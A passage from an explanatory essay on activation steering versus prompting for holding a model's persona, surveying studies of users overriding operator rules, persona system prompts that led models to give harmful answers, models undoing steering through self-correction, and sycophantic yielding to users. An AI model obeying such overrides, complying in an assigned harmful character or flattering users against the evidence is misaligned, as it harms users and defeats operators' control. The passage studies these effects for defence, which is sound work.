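Prompting did better than the vector without pressure and much worse under it. Its score fell from 1.258 to 0.275, but some of that fall may come from the change of concepts between the two tests. The test without pressure used 100 concepts from AxBench. The override test used 20 rule-based ones, such as "include a telephone number in your response", and a program checked whether the answer complied. That test used the same concepts for the prompt and the vector, and the gap between them is large. The vector often failed too, since its score of 0.734 is only a little over a third of the maximum.

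Larger models were easier to override when the operator relied on a prompt. With the instruction before the request, the score was 0.774 for Gemma 2 2B and 0.561 for Gemma 2 9B, and it was lower still for the two models in the table. Wu, Yu and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' skill at following instructions, which also makes them more likely to obey an order to disregard the operator. This is plausible, but it need not hold for every capable model. Developers can train a model to give an operator's instructions priority over a user's, and the test did not measure how much that helps.

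The vector's advantage over the prompt depended on the layer. At the better of two layers, the vector scored 0.808 in the 2B model and 0.952 in the 9B model. At the other layer, it scored 0.557 and 0.518, below the prompt in both models.

Wu, Yu and colleagues also tested Gemma 3 12B with inputs that contained many made-up exchanges breaking the rule. The vector did much better than an instruction at the beginning but only about as well as one placed after the user's request. Oddly, the later position helped in this test but hurt in the other. One possible reason is that the many examples put an instruction at the beginning far from the reply, whereas a direct order to ignore the instructions works at any distance.

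Putting the instruction last is much easier than steering and works with closed models, but the model tends to reveal the instruction in its answer. The reviewer, for example, might open by telling the writer that it was instructed not to soften the verdict.

In all of these tests, the model had to leave something out. Avoiding telephone numbers is a much narrower task than staying blunt, because bluntness affects both word choice and the overall verdict. A vector that suppresses flattery might behave like the vectors in this test, but a user can ask for kinder reviews in many ways without telling the model to disregard its instructions.

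### Vectors against contrary prompts

Lu and colleagues came closer to testing whether a vector can maintain a whole character. They gave three models 1,100 combinations of a harmful question and a system prompt that assigned a character likely to comply. The unsteered models gave harmful answers in 65 to 89% of cases, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% without the system prompt. Steering toward the assistant end of the axis significantly reduced harmful answers. The steered models usually still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer.

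Steering slightly in the opposite direction made models more likely to take on an assigned role completely. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen 3 32B that it was an economist and asked where it came from, the unsteered model answered that Alibaba had developed it, while the steered model answered that it was born in São Paulo. So a vector can strengthen or weaken the effect of a persona prompt.

This is better evidence about characters than the tests with rules, but the character that the vector protected was the default assistant. Post-training had already made the models return to that character readily, which added to the vector's effect. Post-training gives less support to a character such as a blunt reviewer, since the default assistant tends to be diplomatic. The contrary text also came from a system prompt, not from a user arguing over several turns.

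In an example published in November 2026, Ngo and Chattopadhyay used either a prompt or a vector to make Gemma 3 12B solve school math problems in dense technical jargon, which is far from the assistant's usual style. They then added a system prompt that told the model to ignore any request for jargon and use plain English. The prompted model dropped the jargon and explained in simple steps that 50 minutes is 5/6 of an hour, but the steered model kept using phrases such as "pecuniary remittance".

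But the steered answer also failed to address the problem. The excerpt that Ngo and Chattopadhyay print contains no arithmetic, drifts to what seems to be the purchase of a wallet, and proposes using differential calculus. The prompted answer is about babysitting pay, so the two excerpts may be responses to different questions. This single example makes steering look bad. If steering kept the reviewer blunt in the same way, the writer would get a harsh verdict with little connection to the draft.

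### Models that correct themselves

Sometimes a model resists the vector without a user's help. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain ordinary subjects while steering them toward unrelated topics. They set each vector's strength so that first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average. A judge model then looked for replies in which the steered model openly stopped and began again, and scored each attempt.

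In one reply, Llama 3.3 70B began to explain probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and started over, although the vector remained active throughout the reply. The score rose from 0 to 75, though the new attempt still included a stray reference to a law of optics.

Such recoveries were rare. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of steered replies and improved its answer in 3.8%. The four smaller models, from 2 to 27 billion parameters, improved theirs in less than 1%. Steering caused the restarts, since none of 7,892 unsteered replies contained one. These figures cover only explicit corrections, so they exclude any reply in which the model gradually returned to the subject.

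A prompt made the resistance much stronger. When McKenzie and colleagues added a sentence telling Llama 3.3 70B to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, restarts rose to 31.7% and successful restarts to 14.8%. This is direct evidence that text can counteract a vector. A user could type a similar sentence, although nobody in this study was trying to change a character.

To find out what triggers a restart, McKenzie and colleagues gave the beginnings of steered replies to the same model with steering turned off. The unsteered model restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% under steering, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half under steering. Off-topic text alone is therefore enough to trigger a restart. The model doesn't need to detect the vector, which mainly makes recovery harder.

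The steered model's continuations scored 54.5 for relevance after a restart, 30.4 after an equally long passage of ordinary on-topic text, and 8.7 after neither. So recent on-topic text explains roughly half of the improvement after a restart. The rest could come from the wording of the correction or from some process inside the model, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two.

It is unclear how much of this applies to traits. A review steered toward bluntness is still about the draft, so the model may find nothing in it to correct. It would be more likely to correct itself if the writer asked the reviewer to check each reply for unkindness, because a harsh sentence would then count as a mistake. McKenzie and colleagues point out that a model cannot tell helpful steering from harmful steering. The self-correction that protects a model from someone tampering with its activations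 could therefore also undo the operator's vector.

### When the user is right

Some users have a good reason to push back. If the reviewer complains that the detective could not have known about a letter, and the writer points to the page where the detective reads it, a good reviewer would withdraw the criticism. The operator might also want the reviewer to stop being blunt if the writer seems to be in serious distress. A persona prompt can state that exception in a sentence, whereas a constant vector shifts the model's activations by the same amount for every user.

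Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, measured how well models distinguish evidence from insistence. After a model answered a question, they either disputed a correct answer without giving a reason or supplied evidence against a wrong one. They also trained four open models to keep correct answers under unsupported pressure. In three of the models, the training reduced yielding on all four question sets but also reduced responsiveness to evidence on three of the four. In one of the worst cases, Llama 3.1 8B yielded to pressure 33 percentage points less often but accepted good evidence about 50 points less often.

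Steering has the same difficulty because the directions for the two behaviors are similar, and their cosine similarity was typically around 0.6. For example, if the yielding vector were (2, 0) and the updating vector were (1.2, 1.6), subtracting the yielding vector would lower the reading along the updating vector by 1.2. Ma and colleagues tried to avoid this by removing the part of the yielding vector that lies along the updating vector. In this example, that would leave (1.28, −0.96), which is perpendicular to the updating vector, so subtracting it would not change the updating reading.

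Before this correction, only 5 of 36 steering settings improved responses to evidence without increasing yielding, and afterward 10 did. Neither count includes settings that merely preserved the model's response to evidence. But the gains were modest and varied between models, and Ma and colleagues tested steering on only one set of questions. A perpendicular vector can still affect updating in later layers.

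Prompts against sycophancy have a similar drawback, even in much more capable models. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) added a claim to multiple-choice questions and attributed it either to the user or to a source described as reliable. In half of the questions, the model had first chosen a wrong answer and the claim was correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's claim 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When the claim came from the reliable source, the rates were 27% and 98%. Opus 5 looked much less sycophantic, but it also accepted good corrections much less often.

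Shapira and colleagues then tried to reduce sycophancy with system prompts and, in two open models, with activation steering. These methods made the models less likely to follow the user, but also less likely to follow the reliable source. The two reductions correlated at 0.87 in the leading models and 0.90 in the open ones. In the open models, setting 1,000 weights associated with sycophancy to zero also weakened responses to reliable sources, but barely changed performance on unrelated tasks. Sycophancy and following reliable sources therefore seem to share some mechanisms.

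That result concerns deference on questions of fact. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that overly positive feedback on a user's work depends on the same weights, so an operator may be able to reduce flattery without making the reviewer ignore corrections. A vector made from flattering and frank reviews seems safer than one made from cases where the model gave in to a user, because the second is more likely to make the reviewer less responsive to evidence too.
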